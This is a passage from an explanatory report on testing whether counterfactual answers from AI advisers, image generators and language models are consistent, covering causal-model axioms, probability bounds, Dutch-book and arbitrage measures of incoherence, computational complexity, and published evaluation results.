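A causal model with a loop makes all three true. In it, North arms only if West does and East does not, East arms only if North does and West does not, and West arms only if East does and North does not. The equations have exactly one solution, before and after any intervention, so the answers also satisfy reversibility.

But no ranking of worlds by closeness fits them. If North arms in a closest world where at least one of the three states arms, then that world is also a closest world where North arms, so by the first answer East arms there and West does not. It is then also a closest world where East arms, so by the second answer West does arm, which is a contradiction. Starting with East or West leads to a contradiction in the same way. An evaluator who used Lewis's logic would therefore reject answers that fit a causal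 model. This should be rare in practice, since Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that has a loop and still always has a unique solution.

### Changing the past to fit the supposition

An intervention leaves the past alone and overrides one mechanism. People often backtrack instead, keeping every mechanism and asking what must have been different for the supposition to come true. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalises this by keeping the causal laws and changing the background conditions. Several changes may fit the supposition, and the answer may differ from the one for an intervention.

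In the toy model of the economy, the bank keeps its rate unchanged only if inflation is low or there is a slump abroad. Someone who backtracks from "if the bank had kept its rate unchanged" may conclude either that inflation would have been low and no jobs would have been lost, or that there would have been a slump abroad and jobs would have been lost.

Two backtracking answers can break reversibility:

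1. If borrowing had held up, the economy would have kept its jobs.
2. If the economy had kept its jobs, borrowing would have held up.

Suppose borrowing fell and jobs were lost, and an AI answers that if borrowing had held up, the economy would have kept its jobs, and that if the economy had kept its jobs, borrowing would have held up. The first answer can be true because budgets would have been looser. The second is true if the question is what must have been different for the economy to keep its jobs, because under the model's equations it keeps them only when borrowing holds up. Reversibility then implies that the economy did keep its jobs, which is false. If "if" means an intervention, the second answer is wrong, since something such as a wage subsidy could have saved the jobs while borrowing still fell.

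An adviser can also switch readings between questions. It may assume a foreign slump when asked what would have happened without a rate rise, and answer that the economy would have lost jobs. But if the question adds that borrowing held up, it may assume foreign demand was unchanged and answer that the economy would have kept those jobs. If it also believes that borrowing would have held up without the rise, the two answers violate composition, although each is defensible on its own reading.

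*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that the choice of reading can also change what counts as a cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If someone had stopped Billy, Suzy's rock would still have shattered the bottle. But if Suzy doesn't throw either in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle survives in that world, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering.

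### Counterfactuals without interventions

*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) proposes a framework that covers both readings. It treats the actual world and the imagined world as two parts of a single probability distribution, which also specifies how closely the two are linked. Suppose a fair coin lands heads in the actual world. Its chance of landing heads in the imagined world is 50% if the worlds are independent and 100% if they are fully synchronised.

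Park and colleagues give the example of a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. One can ask whether the student would have passed if *forced* to attend, or if *observed* to attend. The answers can differ, because a student who chooses to attend may be more diligent in other ways. They argue that a theory of counterfactuals needs no interventions to handle the second question, and they add interventions separately for the first.

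They do this with a rule that gives the probabilities after setting any group of variables. Setting nothing must leave the original probabilities unchanged, and a variable that has been set must have its set value with certainty, which is effectiveness. Neither condition connects the result of setting X with the result of setting both X and W, so composition may fail. The laws of probability still apply because the answers to questions about the two worlds all come from a single distribution.

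### Vague suppositions and suppositions with "or"

Some suppositions fit several situations. "If the bank had acted differently" could mean a smaller rate rise, a later one or a cut. "If borrowing had held up" leaves open whether households had more money or the government guaranteed their loans, and the effect on jobs might differ between the two. Two answers that seem to conflict may therefore be about different situations.

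Suppositions with "or" are harder still. Halpern's example is the claim that a candidate would have won if he had picked another running mate or used his campaign money better. An intervention sets particular variables to particular values, so it is unclear what it would mean to set one thing "or" another.

Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two Switches in the Theory of Counterfactuals*, tested how people understand counterfactuals. Participants saw a light that was on when its two switches were both up or both down, and off otherwise. Both switches were up, so the light was on. Most participants accepted that if switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off. Far fewer accepted that if the switches were not both up, the light would be off. The two suppositions are logically equivalent for switches with only two positions, but "not both up" seems to make people also think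 of the case where both are down and the light is on.

The logic of closest worlds treats equivalent suppositions as interchangeable, so it can't account for this difference. Evaluators who reword questions automatically should therefore be careful. If a language model has learned its usage from people, it may answer the original and reworded questions differently because it interprets them as describing different cases.

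### A procedure for avoiding false alarms

The evaluator should first state the intervention and what stays fixed. The economist could replace "What if the bank had left its rate alone?" with "Suppose the bank's committee had voted that month to leave the rate alone, for reasons unrelated to the economy, and that inflation, foreign demand and household budgets were as they actually were up to the day of the vote. Would the economy have lost jobs over the following twelve months?" This wording rules out backtracking and gives each variable a date. If chance plays a part, the question should also say whether past chance outcomes stay as they were, and ask for a probability.

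The next step is to choose rules that hold on every reading the wording still leaves open:

| Rule | Several stable outcomes | Chance, without loops | Closest worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Composition | "Might" version only | Holds if actual chance outcomes carry over; otherwise "might" version only | Holds |
| Reversibility | "Might" version only | Holds | Holds if the worlds follow a causal order |
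| Definiteness | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if there is a single closest world |

Effectiveness is the only rule that is safe in every column, but it catches few errors. An evaluator who wants to use the stronger rules must therefore make the questions unambiguous.

Finally, a human evaluator should examine each violation before counting it as an error. The evaluator can ask the adviser how the supposition came about in its scenario and what else was different. If its scenario included a foreign slump, the evaluator should reword all the related questions to exclude one and ask them again in fresh conversations. If the contradiction disappears, the original wording probably caused it. If it remains, at least one answer is wrong on the stated reading. The evaluator should settle on that reading before seeing the new answers, because someone free to reinterpret the questions afterward can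 excuse almost any contradiction.

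## Probability rules for counterfactual answers and measures of violation

An adviser that is unsure what would have happened can state a probability. Composition and the other axioms still hold in each possible background, so together with the laws of probability they rule out many sets of stated probabilities. An evaluator can also measure how far a set is from being consistent, so that an error of one percentage point counts for less than an outright contradiction.

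### One distribution for all the answers

Suppose the economist asks about the coming year, before the bank has decided on its rate. J_1 and J_0 are short for J_{R=1} and J_{R=0}, the values J would take if the rate were set to "rise" and to "no rise". For any binary cause X and binary outcome Y, X, Y_1 and Y_0 correspond to R, J_1 and J_0.

Each background situation fixes the values of R, J_0 and J_1. Correa and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, define the probability of any combination of such values as the total probability of the backgrounds that produce it. J_0 and J_1 therefore have a joint distribution, even though nobody can observe both in the same year. There are four combinations of J_0 and J_1:

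| J_0 | J_1 | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Safe either way |
| 0 | 1 | Lost only if the bank raises its rate |
| 1 | 0 | Lost only if the bank leaves its rate alone |
| 1 | 1 | Lost either way |

Each can occur with R = 0 or R = 1, which makes eight elementary cases.

The actual outcome J needs no cases of its own. By composition, J equals J_1 if the bank raises its rate and J_0 if it does not. Correa and Bareinboim derive the matching rule for probabilities:

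P(Y_x = y, X = x) = P(Y = y, X = x).

Without this rule there would be sixteen cases. Half of them are impossible, such as one where the bank raises its rate, a rise would cause job losses, and no jobs are lost.

The adviser's probabilities are coherent if someone can assign the eight cases non-negative probabilities that add up to 1 and reproduce every answer.

### Limits on the stated probabilities

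The adviser gives three answers about the coming year:

1. If the bank raises its rate, the probability of job losses is 0.7.
2. If the bank leaves its rate alone, the probability of job losses is 0.4.
3. The probability that the economy would lose jobs with a rise but not without one is 0.2.

Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three together are not. The cases in which a rise would bring job losses have a total probability of 0.7. In some of them the economy would lose jobs either way, but those can make up at most 0.4, the probability of job losses without a rise. In the rest, the rise alone is responsible. Their probability is at least

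P(J_1 = 1) − P(J_0 = 1) = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

It is also at most 0.6, the probability that the economy would keep its jobs without a rise. The third answer should therefore be between 0.3 and 0.6. These bounds hold however closely the two imagined years are linked, because they follow from the laws of probability alone.

Answers about what will actually happen can narrow the range. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, found the narrowest possible limits from combined experimental and observational data. *Causality in the Can* (2024), which applies them to Diet Coke and body weight, sets them out in full. In the notation used here, the probability that jobs are lost only because of the rise is at least the largest of

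- 0
- P(J_1 = 1) − P(J_0 = 1)
- P(J = 1) − P(J_0 = 1)
- P(J_1 = 1) − P(J = 1)

and at most the smallest of

- P(J_1 = 1)
- P(J_0 = 0)
- P(R = 1, J = 1) + P(R = 0, J = 0)
- P(J_1 = 1) − P(J_0 = 1) + P(R = 1, J = 0) + P(R = 0, J = 1).

Suppose the adviser thinks the bank is good at choosing the safer option. It gives a 50% chance of a rise, a 25% chance of a rise with job losses, and a 5% chance of no rise with job losses. The overall probability of job losses is then 0.3, lower than under either fixed policy, and the last of the lower limits becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This limit holds because there is a probability of at least 0.4 that a rise would cause job losses but none actually occur. In those cases the bank cannot have raised its rate, so no job losses occur without a rise, and only a rise would cause them. An adviser that answers 0.35 to the third question passes the simple check but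 fails this one.

These limits come from a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are built from weighted sums. The program finds the smallest and largest values that the unknown probability can take across all distributions that fit the known probabilities. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) traces the method to Balke and Pearl.

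An added assumption can sometimes narrow a range to a single number. If a rise never saves jobs, the adviser's third answer must be exactly 0.3. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, instead assume that a variable's responses to different settings of its causes are independent. That would make the third answer 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. They warn that the assumption can fail when a hidden factor affects the outcome under several settings. In the toy model, a foreign slump is such a factor because it causes job losses with or without a rise. The true probability there is 0.4, but the independence formula gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. An evaluator who can't defend such an assumption should accept any answer in the range.

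Population figures can even answer the economist's original question, about a year in which the bank raised its rate and the economy lost jobs. In the toy model, the economy loses jobs in 40% of all years, but would lose them in only 20% if someone set the rate to "no rise". So in at least 20% of years, the economy loses jobs that it would have kept without a rise. The bank must have raised its rate in those years, because otherwise setting the rate to "no rise" would have changed nothing. But a rise and job losses occur together in only 20% of years, so these must be the same years. An adviser that accepts these three figures must therefore also say that, in the economist's year, the economy would certainly have kept its jobs without the rise.

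### A rule that fails for interventions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten rules to test probability forecasts. Seven concern paraphrase, implication, "not", "and" and "or". They apply equally to counterfactual statements, as long as every question assumes the same evidence and describes the same interventions. The other three involve conditional probabilities. One of them states that a probability is the weighted average of its values given that some event Q does or does not happen:

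P(A) = P(A given Q) × P(Q) + P(A given not Q) × (1 − P(Q)).

It is tempting to replace "given that the bank raises its rate" with "if someone set the rate to rise". The rule then fails. Imagine a clinic where half the patients are sick and half are healthy. Doctors treat all the sick patients, who recover only with treatment. They leave the healthy patients untreated, and these recover with or without it. Everyone recovers, so the probability of recovery is 1. If doctors treated everyone, the probability would also be 1, and if they treated nobody, it would be 0.5. Averaging these two figures by the share of patients treated gives

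0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The average is wrong because the 0.5 describes all patients, while the patients who actually go untreated are the healthy ones. The correct formula keeps each outcome together with the treatment that the patient actually receives:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y_1 = 1, X = 1) + P(Y_0 = 1, X = 0) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Correa and Bareinboim prove a more general version, in which X takes the value it would have had under some other intervention. The proof splits the outcome by the value of X and then applies the rule that Y equals Y_x when X = x.

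The figure of 0.75 is instead the share of patients who would recover if a coin toss decided who got treatment. Averaging works then because the toss is unrelated to how patients respond. Without such independence, the two interventional probabilities and the share treated show only that the recovery rate is between 50% and 100%.

The same substitution violates the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Half the patients are untreated, and half of all patients would recover if nobody got treatment, so the product is 0.25. But the share of patients who are untreated and recover is 0.5.

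An evaluator who averaged interventional answers would also reject the adviser that trusts the bank's judgement. The adviser's answers average 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, but it gives job losses a probability of only 0.3. These figures are still coherent, because the bank tends to raise its rate in years when a rise does less harm.

### Dutch books and the linear program

The clearest way to measure an inconsistency is to treat stated probabilities as prices. If the adviser gives a statement a probability of 0.4, it must be willing to buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices on which the adviser loses money whatever happens.

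*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that, for any finite set of statements, the stated probabilities allow no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution produces them all. If a distribution does produce them, every bet priced at those probabilities has an expected profit of zero under it, so no combination of bets can make a profit in every case. The other direction is more useful to an evaluator, because it guarantees that a Dutch book exists whenever the answers are incoherent.

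For the three answers about jobs, the bettor buys a ticket on each statement whose price is too low and sells one on the statement whose price is too high. The table shows the profit from each in dollars:

| Bet | Safe either way | Lost only with a rise | Lost only without a rise | Lost either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "jobs lost if the rate rises" at 0.70 | +0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
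| Buy "jobs lost if it does not" at 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Buy "jobs lost only because of the rise" at 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +1.10 | +0.10 |

The bettor makes at least 10 cents in every case. A ticket's stake is the amount it can pay out, and the three stakes total $3. The guaranteed profit per unit staked is 0.10 / 3 ≈ 0.033.

Nobody could settle these bets, but the theorem requires only that each elementary case determine which tickets pay. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) likewise treats the profit as a measure of incoherence, because nobody can trade against the forecasts it studies.

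Andrews and Sarkar find the best set of bets with a linear program. Number the statements i and the elementary cases j. Let p_i be the stated probability of statement i, and let M_ij be 1 if statement i is true in case j and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses stakes b_i, which are negative for tickets sold, to maximise

the smallest value, over all cases j, of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i),

while keeping the total stake Σ_i |b_i| at 1 or less. Without that cap, the bettor could multiply the stakes and make the profit as large as they liked.

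The program applies causal logic through its list of cases. If the list included all sixteen combinations of R, J, J_0 and J_1, the program would test only the laws of probability. Removing the eight combinations that composition rules out makes it test composition too. As Andrews notes, a program that covers every possible case tests everything the rules imply about the answers, so no further test of the same answers can find another violation.

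Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. The three answers about jobs miss their limit by 0.1. Closing that gap takes changes totalling at least 0.1 across the three answers, so at least one must change by about 0.033 or more. Changing each by that amount is enough, and gives about 0.667, 0.433 and 0.233. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one of the adviser's answers must be wrong by about 0.033 or more.

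Rounding alone could explain this Dutch book. Rounded to one decimal place, the repaired figures are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, exactly what the adviser said, so an adviser with coherent estimates could still produce the Dutch book by rounding to the nearest tenth. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places so that rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

### The logarithmic and frequentist measures

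Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor's profit by having prices move as the bettor trades. In their arbitrage measure, the adviser's probabilities are the opening prices of a market maker, a trader that always offers a price and adjusts it as others trade. Someone who moves a price from p to q earns log q − log p if the statement is true and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The measure is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices.

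For a statement with stated probability a and its negation with stated probability b, the bettor moves the prices to some q and 1 − q. Raising q increases the profit if the statement is true and reduces it if the statement is false. The guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal, which gives

−2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

If a + b = 1, the expression in the outer brackets is 1 and the profit is zero. If the stated probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and, with natural logarithms, makes 0.010 either way. For 0.89 and 0.01, the guaranteed profit is 0.057. Both pairs miss the required total by 0.1, but the measure is more than five times as large for the second pair.

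The frequentist measure starts from an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports the share of runs in which an event occurs. Even with a perfect simulator, these shares vary by chance, with variance p(1 − p)/n for an event of probability p. The measure compares the size of an inconsistency with this variation. For a statement and its negation, it is

|a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 ).

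The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are certain. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, the usual limit for a 99% confidence interval. An inconsistency above 2.58/√400 = 0.129 then counts as a violation. They chose these settings so that the two measures would have similar thresholds. In the arbitrage measure, a profit of 0.01 or more is a violation. A profit of 0.01 is roughly equivalent to giving two rival parties a total probability of 110% of winning an election.

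The next table compares the measures. The last column of figures applies the same methods to the three answers about jobs.

| Measure | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.89 and 0.01 | Jobs: 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 | Violation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per unit staked | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.033 | None set |
| Logarithmic arbitrage | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Frequentist | 0.143 | 0.303 | 0.128 | 0.129 |

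The adviser's answers about jobs are certainly incoherent, but they would narrowly pass both threshold tests because the contradiction is small enough to count as noise under Paleka and colleagues' settings.

### Noise, extreme probabilities and aggregation

Language models often give slightly different answers to the same question. Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody should discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. If the gap between answers is ten times smaller, profit per unit staked is also ten times smaller, but logarithmic arbitrage is about a hundred times smaller. For stated probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51, it is only 0.0001. The logarithmic measure therefore gives very little weight to small errors, whether they come from noise or from a slight but persistent bias.

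The frequentist measure explicitly allows for noise, but n is chosen to set how strict the check is, not to estimate how much a particular model varies. With n = 100, the threshold would be 0.258, and the pair 0.5 and 0.6 would pass. The method also assumes that errors in different answers are independent, which may not be true of a model that makes the same mistake on related questions.

Another way to handle noise is to ask each question several times and average the answers. Andrews and Sarkar show that the profit against the averages can't exceed the average profit against the separate rounds. If the contradiction survives averaging over many rounds, random variation is an unlikely cause. (In their main model, 95% of answers were identical across five rounds, so averaging helped only a little.)

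The measures differ most near 0 and 1. If an adviser gives a statement 89% and its negation 1%, the first answer implies 11% for the negation, eleven times the second answer. Paleka and colleagues consider it counter-intuitive to treat this like the gap between 50% and 60%, as the mostly linear measures of Fluri and colleagues did. Which kind of measure is better depends on how people use the answers. If $1 million is at stake on an event, an error of five percentage points changes the expected loss by $50,000 at any probability, so a linear measure is reasonable. For rare disasters, an elevenfold disagreement about the risk may matter more than the difference in percentage points, and the logarithmic and frequentist measures reflect this better.

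However, the logarithmic measure has no upper limit, so an adviser that is certain of both a statement and its negation gets an infinite score. A single such pair would outweigh thousands of other results. By contrast, profit per unit staked is at most 0.5 for a statement and its negation, and the 0.001 in the frequentist formula limits the frequentist measure to about 32.

Paleka and colleagues combine tests by adding the logarithmic profits, which all have the same unit, so an adviser with ten unrelated contradictions scores worse than one with a single contradiction of the same size. Andrews and Sarkar's program, run on all the answers at once, gives both advisers the same score because the bettor's total stake is capped and the best plan is to bet all of it on the worst contradiction. For the score to reflect the number of contradictions, the evaluator must run the program separately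 on each group of related questions and average the results.

The profit also depends on how many questions a contradiction involves. A gap of 0.1 gives a profit of 0.05 per unit staked when it involves two answers but only 0.033 when it involves three, because the bettor has to spread the stake. Adding questions to a set never lowers the profit and may raise it by exposing a contradiction that was already there. Evaluators should therefore compare advisers only on the same questions.

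### The cost of checking every implication

A linear program is quick to solve relative to its size, but the number of elementary cases grows very fast. With two-valued variables in a known causal order, each case has to specify the value of every variable for every setting of the earlier ones, so n variables give 2^(2^n − 1) cases. That is 8 cases for two variables, 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 for three, 32,768 for four, and more than two billion for five. Without counterfactuals, five variables would have only 32 combinations of values.

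A causal graph can reduce the number of cases. In the graph where the rate affects jobs only through borrowing, five answers determine all the others, so there are 2⁵ = 32 cases instead of 128. But if the graph also implies that some background influences are independent, the evaluator must require certain probabilities to equal products of others. When those probabilities are unknown, a linear program cannot handle the problem.

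Checking stated probabilities for consistency is NP-complete when the rules only add probabilities, as is Halpern's problem of checking yes-or-no answers. In *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024) credit this result to Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo for ordinary probabilities and to Mossé, Ibeling and Icard for interventions and counterfactuals.

This is true even when there are billions of cases, because if any distribution fits the answers, some distribution fits them while giving a positive probability to only about as many cases as there are answers. For example, three stated probabilities need at most four cases. Someone who guessed the right cases could write them down briefly and check them quickly, but finding them is hard.

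Mossé, Ibeling and Icard also found that when rules multiply unknown probabilities, as independence rules do, deciding whether a fitting model exists is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP. Here too, counterfactual statements are no harder than ordinary ones.

Dörfler and colleagues found that this changes when a rule contains a compact sum, such as one over every combination of twenty policy settings, which would take about a million terms to write out. With rules that only add, the problem then becomes harder at each step from ordinary probabilities to interventions to counterfactuals, on standard assumptions in complexity theory. A computer can check interventional statements one intervention at a time without storing the whole model. But a counterfactual statement can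 compare several interventions in the same background, so the computer may need to store all of it, and the model can be exponentially large.

Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) prove in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that if the number of variables and the number of values per variable stay fixed, the time needed to check additive rules grows only polynomially with the length of the question set. They use a linear program over the same kind of elementary cases as above. Both numbers have to stay small, since fixing only one is not enough on standard assumptions. The evaluator can reduce the number of values by merging all those that no question mentions. If an interest rate has twenty possible levels and the questions mention only two, three values are enough: those two and "any other level".

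An evaluator can ask hundreds of questions about three variables and check everything the answers imply. With dozens of variables, it is more practical to test selected rules, as Paleka and colleagues do with groups of two to four questions. But small groups can miss contradictions. Suppose an adviser says there is a 40% chance each that the bank will raise its rate, cut it or leave it unchanged. Any two of these answers are compatible, but the three add up to 120%.

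## Tests of image generators and language models on counterfactual answers

A doctor might ask an image generator what a patient's chest X-ray would have looked like without the disease. Nobody can take that X-ray, but researchers have turned the axioms of composition, reversibility and effectiveness into scores that don't require it. Researchers have also given language models a similar test, in which a model changes a question, changes it back, and should give its first answer again.

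### Three scores for an altered image

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* treats a generator as a function with three inputs: an image, the actual values of the image's causes, and the values to give those causes instead. For a handwritten digit, the causes might be the choice of digit and the colour of the ink. The output should be the image that would have resulted from the same background, with the same slant and the same style of handwriting. The evaluator does not need to know how the generator works inside. Each axiom gives a test:

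- Composition: request a "change" to the values that the causes already have. The image should come back as it was. The score is the average difference in pixel intensity between the two images, so 0 is perfect.
- Reversibility: change a cause, feed the altered image back in, and change the cause back. The score is the difference between the final image and the original, and 0 is again perfect.
- Effectiveness: change a cause and run a separate classifier on the result. If the request was for a 7, the classifier should recognise a 7.

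The evaluator can also repeat the first two tests many times on the same image, so that small errors build up and become visible.

The composition test covers only the simplest case of its axiom, with no prior intervention. The reversibility test is further from its axiom, which concerns two variables that may influence each other. The researchers derive the test by treating the original and the altered image as two such variables. They also assume that the whole background can be recovered from an image and its causes together. This assumption can easily fail. If a generator adds dark glasses to a photograph of a man and then removes them, it has to guess the colour of the eyes they hid, and a wrong guess is not a mistake about cause and effect. For most real images, it is hard to know whether the assumption holds.

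### Results on digits, faces and X-rays

The researchers first tried the scores on handwritten digits in random colours, comparing two common kinds of generator with two deliberately bad ones. The first common kind, a variational autoencoder, compresses an image into a short code and redraws it from the code. The second, a generative adversarial network, is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. One bad generator always returns the original image, and the other draws a random image with the requested digit and colour without using the original.

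| Generator | Composition | Correct digit after a digit change | Reversibility after a digit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original image | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Ignores the original image | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| Adversarial network | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

The first generator still gets 10.5% of the digits right because about one request in ten happens to be for the digit already there.

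Repeating the composition test revealed a fault in the autoencoder that was mostly hidden after a single round. After ten requests for no change, its score had risen from 5.98 to 17.36, close to the 19.04 of the generator that ignores the original image. The images were still digits, but they had lost most of their individual features.

A low and stable composition score can also be misleading. On a set of computer-drawn scenes, an autoencoder scored 1.62 after both one round and ten. Six recorded attributes, such as the colour of the floor and the shape of the object, fully determine each scene, so a generator can redraw it from the attributes without using the image. Because these scenes have no hidden background, the score does not show that a generator can infer one.

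The effectiveness test detected generators that had learned correlations as if they were causal. In another version of the digit images, each digit had its own narrow range of colours. An autoencoder trained on these images also changed the colour when it was supposed to change only the digit. Its average colour error was 10.7% of the colour scale, compared with 1.3% for the same autoencoder trained on random colours. The researchers then resampled the training images to make digit and colour independent, but this only reduced the error to 6.4%. When 1% of the training digits had random colours, resampling reduced the error from 8.5% to 2.3%, because the data contained at least a few examples of every combination of digit and colour.

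The classifier can learn the same false connection. When the researchers rescored the generators with classifiers trained on the digits with narrow colour ranges, the autoencoder's digit accuracy fell from 97% to 54%, although its images had not changed. They consider the ranking of generators fairly robust, because a generator moved by less than one place on average over the four effectiveness scores. On digit accuracy, however, the order of the three generators trained without resampling was reversed. An evaluator working with real photographs usually has only a classifier trained on the available data, and so can't tell how much of a low score comes from the classifier's errors.

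In tests on photographs of faces, there was a trade-off between the scores. The generator described each face with 42 groups of hidden variables and could add or remove a smile or a pair of glasses. When it inferred all 42 groups from the photograph, it preserved the face well, with a composition score of 3.7 (lower is better), but more often failed to make a requested change to the smile. When it inferred only eight groups, it made the change more often, and the classifier's F1 score for smiles, which is 1 when every label is right, rose from 0.85 to 0.93. But the composition score worsened to 20.9. The axioms require both scores to be perfect, so they don't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

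A generator can also fail the composition check because a label is coarse. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (Wu, McConnell and Iriondo, 2024) describes a photograph labelled "not smiling" of a person who is halfway to a smile. When the paper's generator redrew the face with the same label, it removed the half-smile. This counts as a violation, but "not smiling" describes the actual face only roughly, so the request was not really for "no change".

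De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) later applied the three scores to medical images in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*. They tested a new generator on chest X-rays, changing the patient's sex, race, age or disease, and it improved on earlier generators on all three axioms. One check measured how well a classifier could still recognise race after the disease was changed. The classifier's score differed from its score on real X-rays by 16 percentage points with an earlier generator and by 0.6 points with the new one. However, they write that such scores are useful for diagnosing problems with a generator but are not evidence of causal validity.

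### Why good scores do not show that the images are right

Wu and colleagues point out that a generator that always returns the original image is useless for counterfactual questions but gets the best possible score on two of the three tests. It passes composition because the correct response to a request for no change is the original image. It passes reversibility because two changes that do nothing also leave the original image.

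A stricter composition test also fails to catch a generator that never changes anything. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing two routes to the same result. For example, a generator could turn a 3 into a 5 and the 5 into an 8, or turn the 3 into an 8 directly, and the two final images should match. If the generator also passes the simple composition test, this test includes reversibility as a special case, because the last step can lead back to a 3. But a generator that never changes anything ends both routes with the same 3, so only the effectiveness test catches it.

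A generator can score perfectly on all three tests and still give wrong answers. For example, a generator that predicts what people will look like at 60 might turn a photograph of Adam at 30 into his brother Ben at 60, and a photograph of Ben at 30 into Adam at 60. When asked to make the older men young again, it reverses the swap. Both predictions show the wrong brother, but the generator passes because it leaves every photograph as it was when asked for no change, returns the original when a change is undone, and produces faces that a classifier judges to be the requested age.

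Ordinary training data would not reveal the swap, because the collection of faces at each age is correct. Detecting it would require photographs of the same man at both ages. This is why De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues insist on identification, which means that the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer to the counterfactual question. Without identification, two causal models can fit all the data equally well and still predict different appearances for the same person.

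Researchers can measure how much this matters by building a world in which they know the counterfactual truth. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used ellipses. The hidden background is the shape of an ellipse. The generator sees one point and its angle, and has to work out where the point would lie at every other angle on the same ellipse. The table shows the results for four versions of the generator, where lower is better in every column:

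| Version | Composition | Reversibility | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct training | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.76% |
| Background wrongly tied to the angle | 0.063 | 0.346 | 47% |
| Randomness added when inferring the background | 2.950 | 4.173 | 3.1% |
| Effect of the angle exaggerated | 0.032 | 2.598 | 9.8% |

The second version learned from a faulty pairing of backgrounds and training points, which made the inferred background depend on the angle. It still matched backgrounds and points one to one, so it could undo its own changes fairly well, much like the generator that swaps the brothers. An evaluator with only the first two scores would prefer it to the version with added randomness and get about 15 times the error. The fourth version has the same composition score as the correct one but 13 times its error. The comparison did not include an effectiveness score.

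Wu and colleagues found a milder mismatch with handwritten digits. A program can make the digits' strokes thicker or brighter, so the true altered image is known. The best earlier generator in their comparison had a perfect composition score of 0, and their own generator scored slightly worse, but the earlier generator's images were about four times as far from the truth, measured by the mean squared difference between pixels. Checking only the property that changed can also mislead. The earlier generator and a simplified version of the new one had similar errors in stroke thickness, 0.33 and 0.29, but the earlier one's images were three times as far from the truth. It made the strokes roughly as thick as requested but did not preserve the rest of the digit.

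The scores can therefore rule out a generator that fails badly, and the pattern of failures helps locate the fault. To choose between generators with reasonable scores, an evaluator needs either cases with known counterfactuals or an argument that the data identify the answer.

### Double counterfactual consistency in language models

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, developed a test for language models that needs no labelled counterfactual answers, apart from a few used to write example prompts. They call it double counterfactual consistency. It has three steps:

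1. The model answers an ordinary question.
2. The model makes up a change to the question and answers the changed version.
3. The model makes up a second change that undoes the first, and answers again.

The model passes if its first and third answers are the same. Its score is the share of questions on which it passes.

In one example, a shop sold 40 televisions. A quarter were smart TVs, an eighth were analogue, and the rest were OLED. The model Phi-4 correctly answered that the shop sold 25 OLED televisions. It then supposed that a promotion had led the shop to sell five more smart TVs, with the total still at 40, and answered 20. When it cancelled the promotion, it answered 25 again, so it passed.

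Lin and colleagues tested six small open-weight models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The results may not apply to today's leading models, which are much stronger. The questions came from three standard collections: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems) and CruxEval (finding the input or output of short Python programs).

The score did not simply follow accuracy. Most models were more accurate than consistent on GSM8K, but they were generally more consistent than accurate on CruxEval and did badly on both measures on MATH. Lin and colleagues think the models had memorised much of GSM8K, so they could give the right answer without being able to reason about a changed version of the problem.

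The CruxEval result also means the models were often consistent but wrong. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and is consistent on 75%, it gives the same wrong answer first and last on at least 15%. The actual share is uncertain because Lin and colleagues measured accuracy separately, by asking each question twice and counting only the answers that matched. The gap between consistency and accuracy was largest for the Llama models.

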